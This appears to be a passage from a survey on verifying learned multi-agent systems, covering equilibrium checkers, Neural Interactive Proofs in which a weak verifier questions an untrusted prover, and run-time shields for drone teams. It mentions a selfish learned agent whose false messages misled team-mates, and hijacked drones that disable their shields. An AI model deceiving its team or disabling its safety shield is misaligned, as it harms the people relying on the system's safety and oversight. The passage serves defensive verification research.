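The definition of a gain can also depend on how cautious agents are. *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (2012) notes that earlier work expected rational agents to deviate only if they would gain no matter what the Byzantine agents did. Its own model is stricter, so a protocol that passes the earlier test can still fail if an agent would benefit from deviating in even one possible pattern of crashes, as long as the group still reaches agreement.

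### How far equilibrium checkers scale

Several programs can analyze equilibria, but their input is a hand-written model, not trained networks. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, which takes a model of a system and a goal for each agent. EVE can determine whether the system has a Nash equilibrium, and whether a property holds in some or all of its equilibria.

EVE works out what could happen if agents choose equilibrium strategies. Checking a trained team is a different problem, because the team already has its policies, and they may not be in equilibrium. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) is closer to what an operator needs, because it also studies how to check a fixed controller against other agents that respond rationally.

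In the general case, reasoning about equilibria takes an enormous amount of computation. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies goals written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every request eventually gets a reply". The main problems it studies are 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning the worst-case time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for inputs of size n. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. For a restricted but still useful class of goals, some versions of these problems need only polynomial time.

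PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, handles games in which agents act at the same time and outcomes are partly random. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended earlier methods for such games from two groups of players to any number. The method checks that no group can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. However, the user assigns agents to groups in advance, so a successful check doesn't rule out that some agents could gain by forming a new group.

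Equilibria are harder to compute with more than two players, because the problem no longer reduces to linear equations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have used PRISM-games to analyse a communication protocol, but the protocol was specified by hand, not learned. Their 2022 overview lists neural networks and continuous environments as future challenges.

Designers could instead choose a training game whose equilibria have the properties they want. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies a trusted but weak verifier that questions a powerful, untrusted prover, for example about whether a piece of code is correct. Both are neural networks that can learn what messages to send. A valid protocol must usually accept true claims, and must usually reject false ones whatever the prover does.

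How closely equilibria correspond to valid protocols depends on the game. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in an earlier version, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, a pair of strategies can be in equilibrium without being a valid protocol, or be a valid protocol without being in equilibrium. They therefore design new games in which the two match more closely. But this theoretical result doesn't show that training has reached an equilibrium. To prove that a particular trained verifier resists every prover, someone would still have to check its network.

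### Shields that block unsafe actions

A run-time shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The proof concerns the shield and the environment, so the learned policy can be arbitrarily complex.

For the drones on the grid, a simple shield could forbid a drone from entering any cell that another drone occupies or could enter in the same step. If every drone started in its own cell and obeyed this rule, no two would collide, whatever messages they received. Since each drone moves at most one cell per step, the shield would need reliable information only about other drones within two cells of its own.

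A drone's shield mustn't get its neighbours' positions through the channel it is meant to guard against. If the drone learns those positions only from its neighbours' messages, a false message can mislead the shield too. A hijacked drone could still switch off its own shield and ram the others.

Shields can also give attackers new opportunities. Under the simple rule, two drones that want the same cell both have to wait, so an attacker could send false messages that crowd the drones together until none of them can move. The team would stay safe but couldn't finish its task. A better shield would need rules for which drone goes first and a proof that the drones eventually make progress.

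According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems. For continuous movement, engineers can use a mathematical function that defines a set of safe states and shows that the system can always stay inside it. If none is available, a neural network can learn one, but engineers must then verify that network. Farooq and Iqbal recommend combining their method with run-time monitoring, since real conditions may differ from those in the model.

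A shield would also have done little against Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent in the coverage task, because the agent's false messages sent team-mates to cells that were safe to enter but no longer gave any reward.
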